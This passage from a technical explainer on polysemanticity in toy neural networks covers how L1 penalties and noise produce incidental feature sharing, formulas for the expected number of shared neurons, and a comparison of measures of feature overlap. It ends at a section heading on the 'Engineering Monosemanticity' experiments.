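where v is the relative variance of the remaining weights, meaning the variance of their sizes divided by the square of their mean size. If v stays roughly constant, 1/‖Wᵢ‖₁ grows at a steady rate of vλ. Since 1/‖Wᵢ‖₁ is also roughly the size of a typical remaining weight, a typical weight grows steadily from about 1/√m at the start to about 1 at the end, which takes a time of order 1/λ. Halving the penalty roughly doubles the time a feature needs to settle on one neuron, but does not change which neuron that is.

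The relative variance stays within a narrow range for most of the process. For normally distributed starting weights, v is about 0.57 at first and moves towards 1 as the smaller weights drop out. When only a handful are left, v depends on the particular weights, and if the two largest are almost equal, they take longer to separate. The authors say they can prove the rate of decline under reasonable assumptions about the starting weights, as long as there is no interference.

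They also checked the derivation with a numerical simulation. Lecomte published the code, as vlecomte, in *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*. The code simulates a single feature direction with m = 100,000 weights and λ = 0.00001, again without interference. The starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.9/√m, or about 0.003. The program advances time in steps of 0.5, deletes each weight that reaches zero, and stops when one is left.

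In this simulation the threshold starts at about 0.00005, far below a typical weight, so at first nearly all weights grow. After a few units of time the length is close to 1 and the threshold has risen to about 0.004. About four-fifths of the weights are then below the threshold and start to shrink.

The code compares the simulated sum with a predicted value of 1/(1/√m + λt), and the number of remaining weights with the square of that value. Both predictions have a minimum of 1. The predicted number of weights falls from 100,000 at the start to about 5,800 at t = 1,000, 94 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 1/λ = 100,000. The formulas set the unknown constant v to 1, so they can only be expected to match the shape and approximate timing of the decline.

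The comparison tests the derivation's approximations of a settled length and a steady relative variance. It uses one random seed and the same equation as the theory, so it can't show whether a direction behaves this way when other features interfere with it.

### What happens when two features collide

The role of interference is harder to work out, and here *Incidental polysemanticity* argues informally. Its first claim is that interference is weak early in training. Each direction starts with a small random dot product with every other direction, of order 1/√m. The positive ones, which are the only ones that matter, shrink exponentially, because the two features push each other apart:

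d(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)/dt ≈ −(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)(‖Wᵢ‖² + ‖Wⱼ‖²).

The authors compare the strength of the forces by measuring each along Wᵢ. In that direction, interference is of order n/m and the feature benefit is of order 1, so they conclude that the feature benefit dominates whenever m ≥ n.

This is more convincing for wide layers than for narrow ones. With n = 256 and the simulation's starting weights, interference along Wᵢ is about 0.02 at m = 4096, compared with a feature benefit of 0.15. At m = 256, the interference is about 0.33 and exceeds the feature benefit. The positive overlaps still fade quickly, but they may first change which of a feature's weights is the largest.

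The second claim is that interference becomes important again later, when two directions have few nonzero weights left and overlap on just one neuron. If the remaining weights are in random positions, two directions with m′ nonzero weights each share m′²/m neurons on average, where m is the number of neurons in the layer. This average falls to one when m′ = √m. In a layer of 4096 neurons, each direction then has about 64 nonzero weights, so a feature that loses the shared neuron still has about 63 others.

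If the two features have weights a and b on the shared neuron and overlap nowhere else, their dot product is ab. What happens next depends on the signs of a and b.

If a and b have opposite signs, the dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. Neither feature disturbs the other's reconstruction, and no interference force acts on either weight. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. If the neuron is also the winner for both features, both weights keep growing, one towards 1 and the other towards −1, and the neuron ends up polysemantic.

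If a and b have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, which is a malign collision. When both weights are positive, interference shrinks a at the rate ab² and b at the rate a²b. The smaller weight shrinks faster because its rate contains the square of the larger one. If no other force acted, a² − b² would stay constant while both weights fell, so weights of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, would end at 0.3 and 0. Equal weights would both fall to zero. In practice, the feature benefit can then restore the surviving weight, and the other feature has to use a different neuron.

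The argument also assumes that interference does not revive weights that have already reached zero, on the grounds that it will probably be too weak to overcome the penalty. This depends on λ. With 64 weights of about 1/8 each, the push on a zero weight is about (1/8)³, or 0.002. A λ below that would not hold the weight at zero, although the push lasts only while the overlap is positive.

A bigger gap is how malign collisions affect the winning feature. In the example above, the stronger feature kept the neuron, but its weight there fell from 0.5 to 0.3, and another of its weights might by then be larger. Lecomte and colleagues say they cannot yet predict how likely the largest starting weight is to remain the largest, or make confident theoretical claims about the three forces acting together. They suggest studying the limit of very small λ, where interference would act much faster than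 the penalty, so one could assume that no two directions have a positive dot product while the weights are dropping out.

### The expected number of shared neurons

If we accept this account of collisions, counting the shared neurons takes only elementary probability. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. By symmetry, the largest weight of one feature is equally likely to be on any of the m neurons, so the two features of a pair collide with probability 1/m. In half of these collisions the weights have opposite signs, and both features survive on the neuron. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

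n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n(n − 1)/4m ≈ n²/4m.

The square comes from counting pairs, as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people is already more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of shared ones. For 256 features the formula gives these values:

| Neurons (m) | Neurons per feature | Expected shared neurons | Features that share |
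|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 2 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 13% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 8 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 | 0.8% |

So the expected number of collisions falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 neurons, or 64 for every feature. At that width, if collisions are roughly independent, about 63% of training runs would still produce at least one shared neuron. Reducing this to 5% would take over 300,000 neurons.

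Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula by training full networks, with all three forces present, on 256 features and between 256 and 4096 neurons. Every weight in the trained networks was either 0 or close to 1 or −1, which left little doubt about which neurons were polysemantic. Their number fell in proportion to 1/m, and the researchers describe the constant of 1/4 as fairly accurate. With that constant, the number of shared neurons falls from about 64 to about 4 over the range tested.

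The experiment is the main evidence that the informal steps do not introduce large errors, since it includes the interactions that the theory leaves out. But the number of features, n, was 256 throughout, so the experiment tests only how sharing depends on the number of neurons. The claim that sharing grows with the square of the number of features rests on the pair-counting argument. The widest networks also provide little evidence about the exact constant, because when the expected count is 4, the actual count varies by chance by about 2 in either direction between runs. The claim that a layer needs about n²/4 neurons to avoid sharing extends the formula to four times the largest width tested.

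The formula works even for narrow layers, which may seem surprising because many neurons there attract three or more features. Suppose that 256 features each land at random on one of 256 neurons with a random sign, and that each combination of neuron and sign can keep only one feature. About 40 neurons then hold two features, and about 54 features are displaced. The formula gives 64 shared neurons, so some displaced features must settle on neurons that already hold a feature of the opposite sign. If they settle at random among the free combinations, the expected number of shared neurons is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2), or 63.9. If they all moved to empty neurons, the number would stay near 40.

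This also shows that the formula rests on a weaker assumption than the winner-take-all argument. Each feature's final neuron and sign only have to be close to random with respect to those of the other features, even if the feature doesn't end up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest. Early interference or a malign collision could change the winner for many features and leave the count about the same, so an accurate count does not confirm that the largest starting weight usually wins. Testing that would require comparing each feature's starting weights with its final neuron.

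### Overlap next to empty dimensions

At m = n = 256, the formula implies that 64 neurons hold two features each, 128 hold one, and the other 64 hold none. For each shared neuron there is an empty one that could have taken the second feature.

The two features on a shared neuron form an antipodal pair, with a dot product of about −1. In a layer with too few dimensions, such pairs make room for more features. Here the network does not use the space they save, but they still count as superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt.

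Further training does not separate the pair. If one feature gradually rotated from the shared neuron to an empty one, with its length fixed at 1, its reconstruction would stay perfect. But during the move it would have weights on two neurons and so, like the rotated code, a higher L1 penalty. The penalty that gives each feature a single neuron therefore also keeps it there, even though the shared and unshared solutions have the same loss. Lecomte and colleagues suggest splitting a shared neuron into two slightly different copies and training further, which might get around this barrier.

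Runs with many shared neurons reach the same loss as runs with none, so keeping the lowest-loss run out of many, as Elhage and colleagues did, would not remove incidental sharing. An experimenter would have to look at the weights to tell these runs apart.

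## How far does that result depend on the data and on the pressure towards sparsity?

In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, shared and unshared arrangements have the same loss partly because each training input contains at most one active feature. The L1 penalty then determines the form of the solutions by pushing each feature onto a single neuron. Commenters on the original post questioned both choices.

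### When features occur together

One commenter thought the result was probably very sensitive to the training data. If each feature were active independently and not too rarely, some inputs would contain both features of a colliding pair. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, and probably to zero if features were active often enough and training lasted long enough.

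Sharing neurons does increase the loss on such data. If each feature is active with probability p, two features with opposite signs on one neuron add the expected error of 2p² calculated earlier, while two features on separate neurons add none. With about n²/4m shared neurons, the total is roughly n²p²/2m. For 256 features, 256 neurons and p = 0.01, the 64 shared neurons together add about 0.013 to the loss, only slightly more than the 0.01 that leaving out one feature would add.

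The lowest loss now requires a separate neuron for every feature, but training may still not reach that arrangement. Suppose two features share a neuron, and one rotates by an angle φ towards an empty neuron with its length fixed at 1. The expected error falls by 2p² sin²φ, which is roughly proportional to φ² for small angles, while the L1 penalty rises by about λpφ, in proportion to φ. For a small enough rotation, the penalty therefore rises by more than the error falls, so the shared arrangement remains a local minimum, a point from which every small change raises the loss.

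The size of this barrier depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the frequency of the features:

| λ divided by p | Angle at the top of the barrier | Height of the barrier, relative to the final saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4° | 0.06% |
| 1 | 11° | 5% |
| 10 | 37° | 160% |

In the first case, the randomness of training on small batches of data could plausibly carry a feature over the barrier, but in the last, the feature would probably stay where it is.

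Co-occurrence also matters earlier, before the features have settled. Once two directions have a length near 1, a positive dot product of size d adds 2pd² to the loss, and a negative one of the same size adds 2p²d². Co-occurrence therefore makes features with opposite signs repel each other too, but only p times as strongly as features with the same sign. This weak force has a long time to act, because a feature takes a time of order 1/λ to settle on one neuron. Most opposite-sign collisions should break up while both features still have other neurons available if p is much larger than λ, but most should survive if p is much smaller.

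Lecomte agreed that the result was sensitive to this assumption, but called it "fairly realistic" because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all process to dominate most of the time. The commenter found this plausible, but wished that the model had an adjustable frequency of co-occurrence, to measure its effect on the number of shared neurons. It is unclear whether anyone has since run that experiment.

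The calculation above suggests that rarity alone is not enough to support Lecomte's reply. For features that are not independent, p² becomes q, the probability that both are active, and the barrier depends on how λ compares with q/p, the share of one feature's appearances in which the other is also present. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, q/p is 0.01, a thousand times the λ of 0.00001 in the simulation of a single feature. At a penalty that weak, the commenter's prediction looks more likely to be right. If the two features exclude each other, as "the text is in French" and "the text is in Korean" mostly do, sharing a neuron does no harm at any λ. Training on realistic data might therefore remove many of the random collisions and leave mainly those between features that almost never occur together.

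*Incidental polysemanticity* mentions another way such features could share a neuron harmlessly. If two features never occur in the same context, a network could use the context to distinguish them. The features would then not need opposite signs, so the limit of two features per neuron might not apply.

Co-occurrence can have the opposite effect in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes polysemantic SAE units to features that are often active together, whether or not they are correlated. (Two independent features that are each active half the time are uncorrelated, but both are active on a quarter of inputs.) According to the paper, SAEs mix features because they have to keep reconstruction error low under a constraint on their code. A unit that represents two features can help with this if the features usually appear together.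 In the toy model, by contrast, two features on one neuron have opposite signs and cancel when they appear together. The SAE result therefore doesn't show what would happen to incidental sharing if features co-occurred more often.

### Without the L1 penalty

The same commenter asked why the model needs an L1 penalty. On the original data, an opposite-sign collision does not increase the loss with or without the penalty, so removing it would not eliminate collisions. The commenter expected its removal to produce "a complicated mess" in which every neuron was highly polysemantic, and so more polysemanticity than with the penalty.

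Lecomte accepted that without the penalty, every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature. But the penalty partly serves to give the layer a privileged basis. Without it, as in the basic toy model, counting mixed neurons would reveal little about the network, though the angles between feature directions would still be meaningful. With at least as many neurons as features, a solution is optimal if all the directions have length 1 and are at least 90 degrees apart. Lecomte thought it unclear whether to call such solutions polysemantic, and the commenter accepted this answer.

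Without the penalty, we can estimate those angles from the starting dot products, which have a typical size of 1/√m. Training removes the positive half, but in a wide layer it should leave the negative ones roughly unchanged, since nothing in the loss acts on them directly. Each feature then keeps about n/2 small negative overlaps, whose squares add up to about n/2m. With the penalty, each feature has a chance of about n/2m of sharing its neuron, in which case it has a single overlap of −1, so the expected sum of squares is also about n/2m.

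For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, this sum is about 0.03 with or without the L1 penalty. Without the penalty, every feature has 128 overlaps of about −0.016, whereas with the penalty it has a 3% chance of one complete overlap. The penalty concentrates the overlap in a few pairs of features and aligns those pairs with neurons, but by this estimate it does not increase the total overlap.

The model shows that an L1 penalty on the activations can turn small accidents in the starting weights into neurons that represent two unrelated features, even when other neurons are free. But it doesn't show that networks with the penalty are more polysemantic than networks without it. Counting every neuron that responds to more than one feature, the penalty reduces the number from all of them to about n²/4m. The theory also doesn't predict that a stronger penalty produces more sharing, because the penalty's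 strength, λ, determines how long a feature takes to settle but doesn't appear in the formula for the number of shared neurons.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares several strengths of L1 penalty on the neuron activations in a different toy model. Penalties that were too weak produced more polysemantic solutions, while those that were too strong hurt performance on the task. This is compatible with Lecomte and colleagues' result, because a penalty can remove most of the mixing in a layer and still leave the pairs of features that started on the same neuron.

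It is less certain how far the result extends beyond L1 regularisation. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that L1 regularisation is not very common and is not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. They suggest looking for similar winner-take-all processes in networks with nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Another commenter asked for a demonstration in a model with more neurons than features and a nonlinear hidden layer, where the nonlinearity would make the neurons special axes without any penalty.

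### Noise in place of a penalty

The later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, used theory and experiments to argue that neural noise can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. The process still begins with chance at initialisation, but noise can replace the L1 penalty only if, like the penalty, it favours directions that lie along a single neuron, and many kinds of noise do not.

Suppose that each hidden activation receives an independent random disturbance ξₖ with mean 0 and variance σ². For a feature with direction w, this shifts the value that enters the output ReLU by w·ξ = Σ wₖξₖ. The variance of the shift is

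E[(w·ξ)²] = σ²‖w‖²,

which depends only on the length of the direction. A direction on one neuron and a direction spread over a thousand receive the same amount of noise. Penalising this variance is the same as putting an L2 penalty on the weights, which has no preferred axis.

The fourth moment, the average of the fourth power, does depend on the axes:

E[(w·ξ)⁴] = 3σ⁴‖w‖⁴ + κσ⁴ Σ wₖ⁴.

Here κ is the excess kurtosis of the noise, which is its kurtosis minus 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. For a direction of length 1, the sum Σ wₖ⁴ is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 1/m′ if it is spread evenly over m′ neurons. The fourth moment is therefore smallest for a single neuron when κ is negative and largest when κ is positive. Normally distributed noise has κ = 0 and the same fourth moment in every direction, because rotation doesn't change its distribution.

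The lowest possible value is κ = −2, for noise that is either σ or −σ with equal probability. On a single neuron, this noise shifts the output by σ in either direction, and the fourth moment is σ⁴. If a direction is split equally between two neurons, the two noise terms cancel half of the time and otherwise add up to a shift of 1.41σ. The variance is still σ², but the fourth moment is 2σ⁴. As the direction is spread over more neurons, the sum approaches a normal distribution and the fourth moment approaches 3σ⁴. Heavy-tailed noise, which a later ablation experiment includes, has a positive κ and should favour spreading the weights.

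However, the loss contains squared errors, not fourth powers, so the shape of the noise can affect it only through the output ReLU. When an inactive feature is at right angles to the active one, the ReLU removes the negative half of any symmetric noise and leaves an expected squared error of σ²/2, whatever the kurtosis and however many neurons the direction uses. The number of neurons matters when the two directions have a negative dot product, because the noise then has to exceed a threshold to cause any error. If the dot product is −σ/2, two-valued noise causes an expected squared error of about 0.13σ² when the inactive feature lies on one neuron and 0.21σ² when it is split between two. Random starting directions have negative dot products with about half of the others, so this preference for one neuron can operate from the beginning of training.

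Noise also makes sharing a neuron less neutral than it was with the L1 penalty. When two features have separate neurons and one is active, noise still reaches the output of the other. When they share a neuron with opposite signs, the active feature holds the other's output well below zero, and noise smaller than 1 has no effect. If every feature lies on one neuron and only one feature is active at a time, a shared pair has a slightly lower loss than a separated one. The choice of partner is still accidental, but the loss in this setting favors pairs. Shi and colleagues list both penalties and noise as pressures that can preserve an initial collision, and say that the results establish the mechanism in "stylized settings".

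The idea that noise can produce sparse codes is older than this model. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* points out that the standard approximation for training with small amounts of noise, which turns the noise into an L2 penalty, does not explain why activations become sparse. The paper therefore analyses noisy training without the approximation and finds that such training favours few active neurons, activations far from the point where the neuron switches on or off, and specialised weights.

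The explanation there relies on a ReLU in the hidden layer. If a neuron's input is strongly negative, noise cannot push it above zero, so the neuron stays off and passes no noise on. This mechanism doesn't require noise with a negative κ, and it may be more relevant to ordinary networks than the fourth-moment argument, since many of them have ReLUs in their hidden layers. But it explains why few neurons are active at a time, not why each neuron would represent only one feature, since a neuron that responds to two rare features is also off for most inputs.

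### The number of mixed solutions

An informal online note argued that, even without a penalty or noise, a network with enough room for all its features may end up in superposition by default, because monosemantic solutions are only a tiny fraction of all low-loss solutions. A commenter objected that the note treated superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and the note's author promised to revise it. The same distinction appears in the title of another post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

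The objection weakens the argument considerably. In a layer without a privileged basis, almost every rotation of a set of orthogonal directions mixes all the neurons, so monosemantic solutions are extremely rare. But the rotated directions remain orthogonal, as in the code rotated by 45 degrees, so none of these solutions is in superposition. The abundance of mixed solutions therefore explains why neurons look mixed in such a layer, but does not explain why directions would overlap.

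In Lecomte and colleagues' model, the penalty removes the rotations, and we can count the remaining arrangements of features on neurons. With 256 features and 256 neurons, fewer than one in 10⁷⁵ of these arrangements gives each feature its own neuron. With 4,096 neurons, about 1.6% do. If training were equally likely to produce any of the arrangements, the expected number of shared neurons would be almost the same as in the collision argument.

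Counting the possible arrangements gives the right answer here only because the starting weights of different features are random and independent, so the resulting arrangement is close to random. If each feature started close to its own neuron, it would stay there during training, however many shared arrangements existed. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* provides some evidence that the starting point matters in this way. Networks that started with negative biases and had no penalty became about as monosemantic as the best network with an L1 penalty, and reached a lower loss.

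## How is feature sharing measured when the true features are known?

In a toy model, the experimenter can switch on one feature at a time and record how every neuron responds, or read the feature directions from the weights. Some measures of feature sharing therefore describe neurons and others describe directions, and the two kinds often give different results for the same network.

### Scoring a neuron by its responses

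The simplest measure is the number of neurons with a large weight for more than one feature. It worked well for Lecomte and colleagues because the trained weights in their networks were all close to 0, 1 or −1. Most networks also have weights of intermediate sizes, and for these a graded score is more informative.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* introduced such a score for models with 512 features. If hₖ(j) is the activation of neuron k when feature j alone is active at unit strength, the neuron's score is

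rₖ = maxⱼ hₖ(j) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hₖ(j))).

A neuron's score is its strongest response divided by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to two scores 1/2. The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ in the denominator prevents division by zero when a neuron never responds. Such a neuron scores 0, so it doesn't count as monosemantic, although it isn't polysemantic either.

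The researchers generally call a neuron monosemantic if its score is above 0.999. This threshold is strict because the neuron's responses to all other features combined must be less than about 0.1% of its strongest response. With 511 other features, the average response to each must be less than about two millionths of the strongest. To check the score, the researchers plotted every neuron's activation for every single-feature input. Many of the highest-scoring neurons responded to just one feature, and some of the lowest-scoring ones responded to a large fraction of the features.

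The sum leaves out negative responses because, in models with activation functions such as GELU, they mean that the neuron is off. GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that gives small negative values for inactive neurons. For a task that also had negative inputs, the researchers added each neuron's response to a feature and its response to the feature's negative, since some neurons had learned to respond to the negative.

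The score includes a neuron's bias, so a neuron can score low even if only one feature affects it. Suppose that a ReLU neuron has a weight of 1 for one feature, no weight for the other 511, and a bias of 0.1. It responds with 1.1 to its own feature and with 0.1 to each of the others, so its score is 1.1/52.2, or about 0.02. The low-scoring neurons in the paper tended to have positive biases, which may explain part of their low scores.

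Second, the score depends only on inputs with a single active feature. A ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 0.5 when only the first feature is active and 0 when only the second is, so it scores 1. But when both are active it outputs 0.9, so the second feature does affect the neuron in a way the score doesn't measure.

### Scoring a neuron by its derivatives

A different approach is to measure how much each feature changes a neuron's activation. Plettscher's bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, does this to study what happens when neurons are removed from a network. It defines a neuron as representing a feature if the absolute derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to that feature exceeds a threshold θ for at least one combination of feature values. A feature that suppresses a neuron therefore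 counts as much as one that activates it.

To grade how polysemantic a neuron is, Plettscher considered three options:

- Counting the derivatives above θ. Someone has to choose θ by hand, and a derivative barely above it counts as much as a very large one.
- Treating the derivatives as a probability distribution and calculating its entropy, which is higher when more features matter. But a neuron with one feature then gets the same value as a neuron with none.
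- Dividing the sum of the absolute derivatives by the largest one. This needs no threshold, and a neuron with no nonzero derivative gets 0.

The thesis uses the third option in its experiments and interprets the result as the number of features that the neuron represents. This count is exact if all the nonzero derivatives are equal, but it can be wrong otherwise. For example, one derivative of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 give the same result as two derivatives of 1.

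Each derivative is constant in a linear network but depends on the input in a ReLU network, so Plettscher used integrated gradients for the latter. These average the derivative over 50 steps as one feature rises from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0. Because only one feature changes, the average equals the neuron's activation with that feature present minus its activation with no features present. The bias alone therefore doesn't make a neuron look polysemantic, although it does with the response score.

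However, the method can miss the suppression that the definition was meant to include. For example, a ReLU neuron with no bias and weights of 1 and −1 on two features represents both by the definition, because the second feature cancels the neuron's response to the first. But the integrated gradient starts from an input with no active features, where the neuron is already off and the second feature cannot lower its output further. The second feature therefore scores 0, and the neuron appears monosemantic.

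Plettscher's networks also show that feature sharing can be unavoidable even in a wide layer. In one linear experiment, 32 features pass through 10 input dimensions before reaching a layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron has 10 input weights, so it can generally cancel its response to at most 9 features and must respond to at least 23. High measured sharing in this layer therefore reflects the narrow input, and adding neurons would not lower it.

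The thesis adds a measure of how well the network as a whole covers the features. It divides each neuron's derivatives by their sum, adds up the shares that each feature receives from all neurons, caps this total at 1 and averages over the features. It is meant to distinguish a network that represents 3 features from one that represents 100, when both have two features on each neuron. But a layer of 128 identical neurons that all respond equally to 32 features would get the maximum of 1, though nothing could recover any individual feature from it. The values of 0.95 and above that Plettscher reports for the unpruned networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks kept the features apart.

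### Measuring overlap between directions

Direction measures are based on the angles between feature directions. The mean absolute cosine is the average of |Wᵢ·Wⱼ| / (‖Wᵢ‖‖Wⱼ‖) over all pairs of features. The total squared overlap is the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j, so each pair counts twice. Rotating the hidden space changes neither measure.

If all directions have length 1 and there are more features than dimensions (n > m), the total squared overlap has a minimum:

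Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

Shi and colleagues derive this from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the table of all dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when these m are equal, which gives m × (n/m)² = n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared dot products. The diagonal contributes n to that sum, so the remaining dot products contribute at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

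For five features in a plane, the minimum is 7.5. A regular pentagon reaches it even though its pairs of directions overlap unequally, with an absolute cosine of 0.31 for neighbouring directions and 0.81 for the others.

The bound makes it possible to estimate how much overlap a network could have avoided. With 256 features in 128 dimensions, the minimum total overlap is 256, and a layer in which every neuron holds two features with opposite signs reaches this minimum. In Lecomte and colleagues' model with 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula for collisions predicts 64 shared neurons and so a total overlap of 128. All of this overlap is avoidable, because each feature could have its own neuron. The comparison only makes sense if n counts the features that the network represents, since dropping features also reduces overlap.

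Feature capacity measures the same overlap separately for each feature, as the fraction of a dimension that the feature receives. For directions of length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + the sum of its squared overlaps with all other features). *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* also interprets capacity as the squared correlation between a feature's value and a linear readout along its own direction, assuming independent features with equal variance. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron each have a capacity of 1/2, which equals the R² limit for linear readouts calculated earlier.

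A decoder with a ReLU can do much better. Shi and colleagues introduce the packing degree to measure recovery itself. For a given type of decoder and tolerance ε, it is the size of the largest set of features in superposition, as defined earlier, divided by the number of dimensions m.

A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. But a layer that stores m features along orthogonal directions has a packing degree of 0, because none of them overlap. The 256-neuron layer above has a packing degree of 0.5, because 128 of its features overlap and a decoder can recover them all when only one is active at a time.

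### Four small codes compared

Four codes small enough to calculate by hand show how the measures differ. All have a linear hidden layer without biases.

1. Separate neurons: two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).
2. Rotated code: the same directions rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).
3. Opposite signs: two features on one neuron, with weights of 1 and −1.
4. Triangle: three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

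| Code | Neurons with several features | Response score of each neuron | Derivative ratio of each neuron | Mean absolute cosine | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0 of 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated code | 2 of 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite signs | 1 of 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 of 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The first two codes have the same mean absolute cosine and capacity, but the number of mixed neurons goes from none in the first to all in the second. Both results are correct because the second code, which is rotated, mixes features within neurons without making the feature directions overlap.

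The response score disagrees with the neuron count because it ignores negative responses. The neuron with weights of 1 and −1 has one positive response, so it scores 1 and counts as monosemantic. That score would be correct with a ReLU on the hidden layer, because the neuron would stay off for the second feature and the network would lose that feature. The score was not designed for linear hidden layers, where a decoder can also use the −1.

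Both neurons of the triangle also score 1, although one responds to all three features and the other to two. Reversing the sign of the first neuron's weights does not change the dot products or the network's output, but it changes that neuron's responses from 1, −0.5 and −0.5 to −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and its score from 1 to 0.5. Reversing the sign of the second neuron's weights in the rotated code leaves that neuron with no positive response, and its score becomes about minus seven billion.

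The derivative ratio avoids these problems by using absolute values. But it is 2 for every mixed neuron in the table, including the one that responds to three features, because two of that neuron's derivatives are half as large as the third. It also can't distinguish the rotated code from the triangle, in which the features do overlap.

Features overlap more in the opposite-sign pair than in the triangle, as measured by both mean absolute cosine and capacity. The triangle is more mixed when measured by the number of features on a single neuron.

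### The same measures in a wider layer

The disagreements grow with the size of the layer. In the layer with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons hold two features, 128 hold one, and 64 are empty. The neurons with two features all have a response score of 1, because each has one positive weight. About half of the neurons with one feature have a negative weight, so they have no positive response and score 0. Applying the 0.999 threshold to this layer would therefore classify every polysemantic neuron as monosemantic and reject about half of the truly monosemantic ones. The derivative ratio would correctly be 2, 1 and 0 for neurons with two, one and no features.

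The mean absolute cosine has a different weakness, since it can be close to zero even when many features share neurons. In the trained layer, half of the features share a neuron, but only 64 of the 32,640 pairs of features overlap, so the mean is about 0.002. If half of n features are in opposite pairs, the mean is 0.5/(n − 1), which falls as n grows. For 256 random directions in the same space, the mean would be about 0.05, or 25 times as high, though hardly any two would be close to parallel. The mean capacity differs much less, at 0.75 in the trained layer and about 0.5 for the random directions. Each feature's largest absolute cosine is a better measure for finding complete collisions, and it is 1 for half of the features in the trained layer.

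### Choosing a measure and a threshold

Which measure to use depends on the question:

- To find out what it means when a ReLU neuron is active, use the response score. If the hidden layer is linear, use the derivative ratio.
- To find out whether features interfere with each other, use capacity or the squared overlap.
- To find out whether the network could have avoided the overlap, compare the total with n(n − m)/m.
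- To find out whether the network still stores usable values, use the packing degree or R², and state the decoder and how often the features are active.

Any count also depends on its threshold, unless the values fall into clearly separate groups. For example, if 256 random directions of length 1 are spread over 4,096 neurons, a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.016. With a threshold of 0.1, no neuron has at least two weights whose magnitudes are above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, about 200 neurons do, and with 0.03, practically all 4,096 do.

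The response scores in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* are better separated, with a sharp spike at 1 in the distribution plotted for a network with 1,024 neurons. Even so, the paper describes the exact threshold as "an arbitrary choice", and the choice affects some results. In one trained network, 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron that scored above 0.999, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9, every feature would have had a monosemantic neuron.

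Measures that apply a threshold to weights or derivatives also depend on scale. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but doubles the neuron's derivatives and can push more of them above θ. A training penalty that shrinks all weights can lower the number of large ones without separating any features. The response score and the derivative ratio don't depend on scale, because it cancels out.

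The choice of tolerance can reverse the ranking of two codes by packing degree. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 and is active on 5% of inputs. With a ReLU decoder, R² is about 0.95 for each feature of the opposite-sign pair and 0.97 for each feature of the triangle. At a tolerance of 0.1, both codes qualify, and the packing degree is 2 for the pair and 1.5 for the triangle. Lowering the tolerance to 0.04 reduces the pair's packing degree to 0 and leaves the triangle's at 1.5.

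## Can learning rate, biases and width steer a network towards one feature per neuron?

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger used the response score to test whether ordinary training choices can give each feature its own neuron. They describe their results as preliminary. On their main task, some networks had a separate neuron for nearly every feature and others for very few, but their losses were almost the same.

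### The network and its three tasks

The data have n = 512 features. In the standard setting, each is active on 1 input in 64, with a random value between 0 and 1, so an average input contains 8 active features. The network doesn't receive the features directly. A fixed random matrix P first compresses them into 64 numbers, x = Pf, where f is the list of feature values. The network then computes

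h = ReLU(Ax + b), y = Bh,

where A and B are weight matrices, b is a list of biases and h contains the activations of m hidden neurons, usually 1,024. Unlike the toy autoencoders described earlier, this network has a ReLU on its hidden layer and none on its output. Its width, m, can also change while the number of features and the size of the input stay fixed.

The researchers trained it on three tasks:

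- The feature decoder has to recover all 512 feature values from the 64 inputs.
- The re-projector has to output Qf, a different random compression of the same features into 64 numbers.
- The absolute-value calculator receives the compressed difference between two lists of features, P(f₁ − f₂), and has to output the absolute value of each of the 512 differences.

All three use squared error and fresh random data in every batch. With 1,024 neurons, the network has two for each feature, so a lack of neurons can't explain any sharing. But compressing the features to 64 numbers makes them overlap before they reach the hidden layer.

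### Same loss, different neurons

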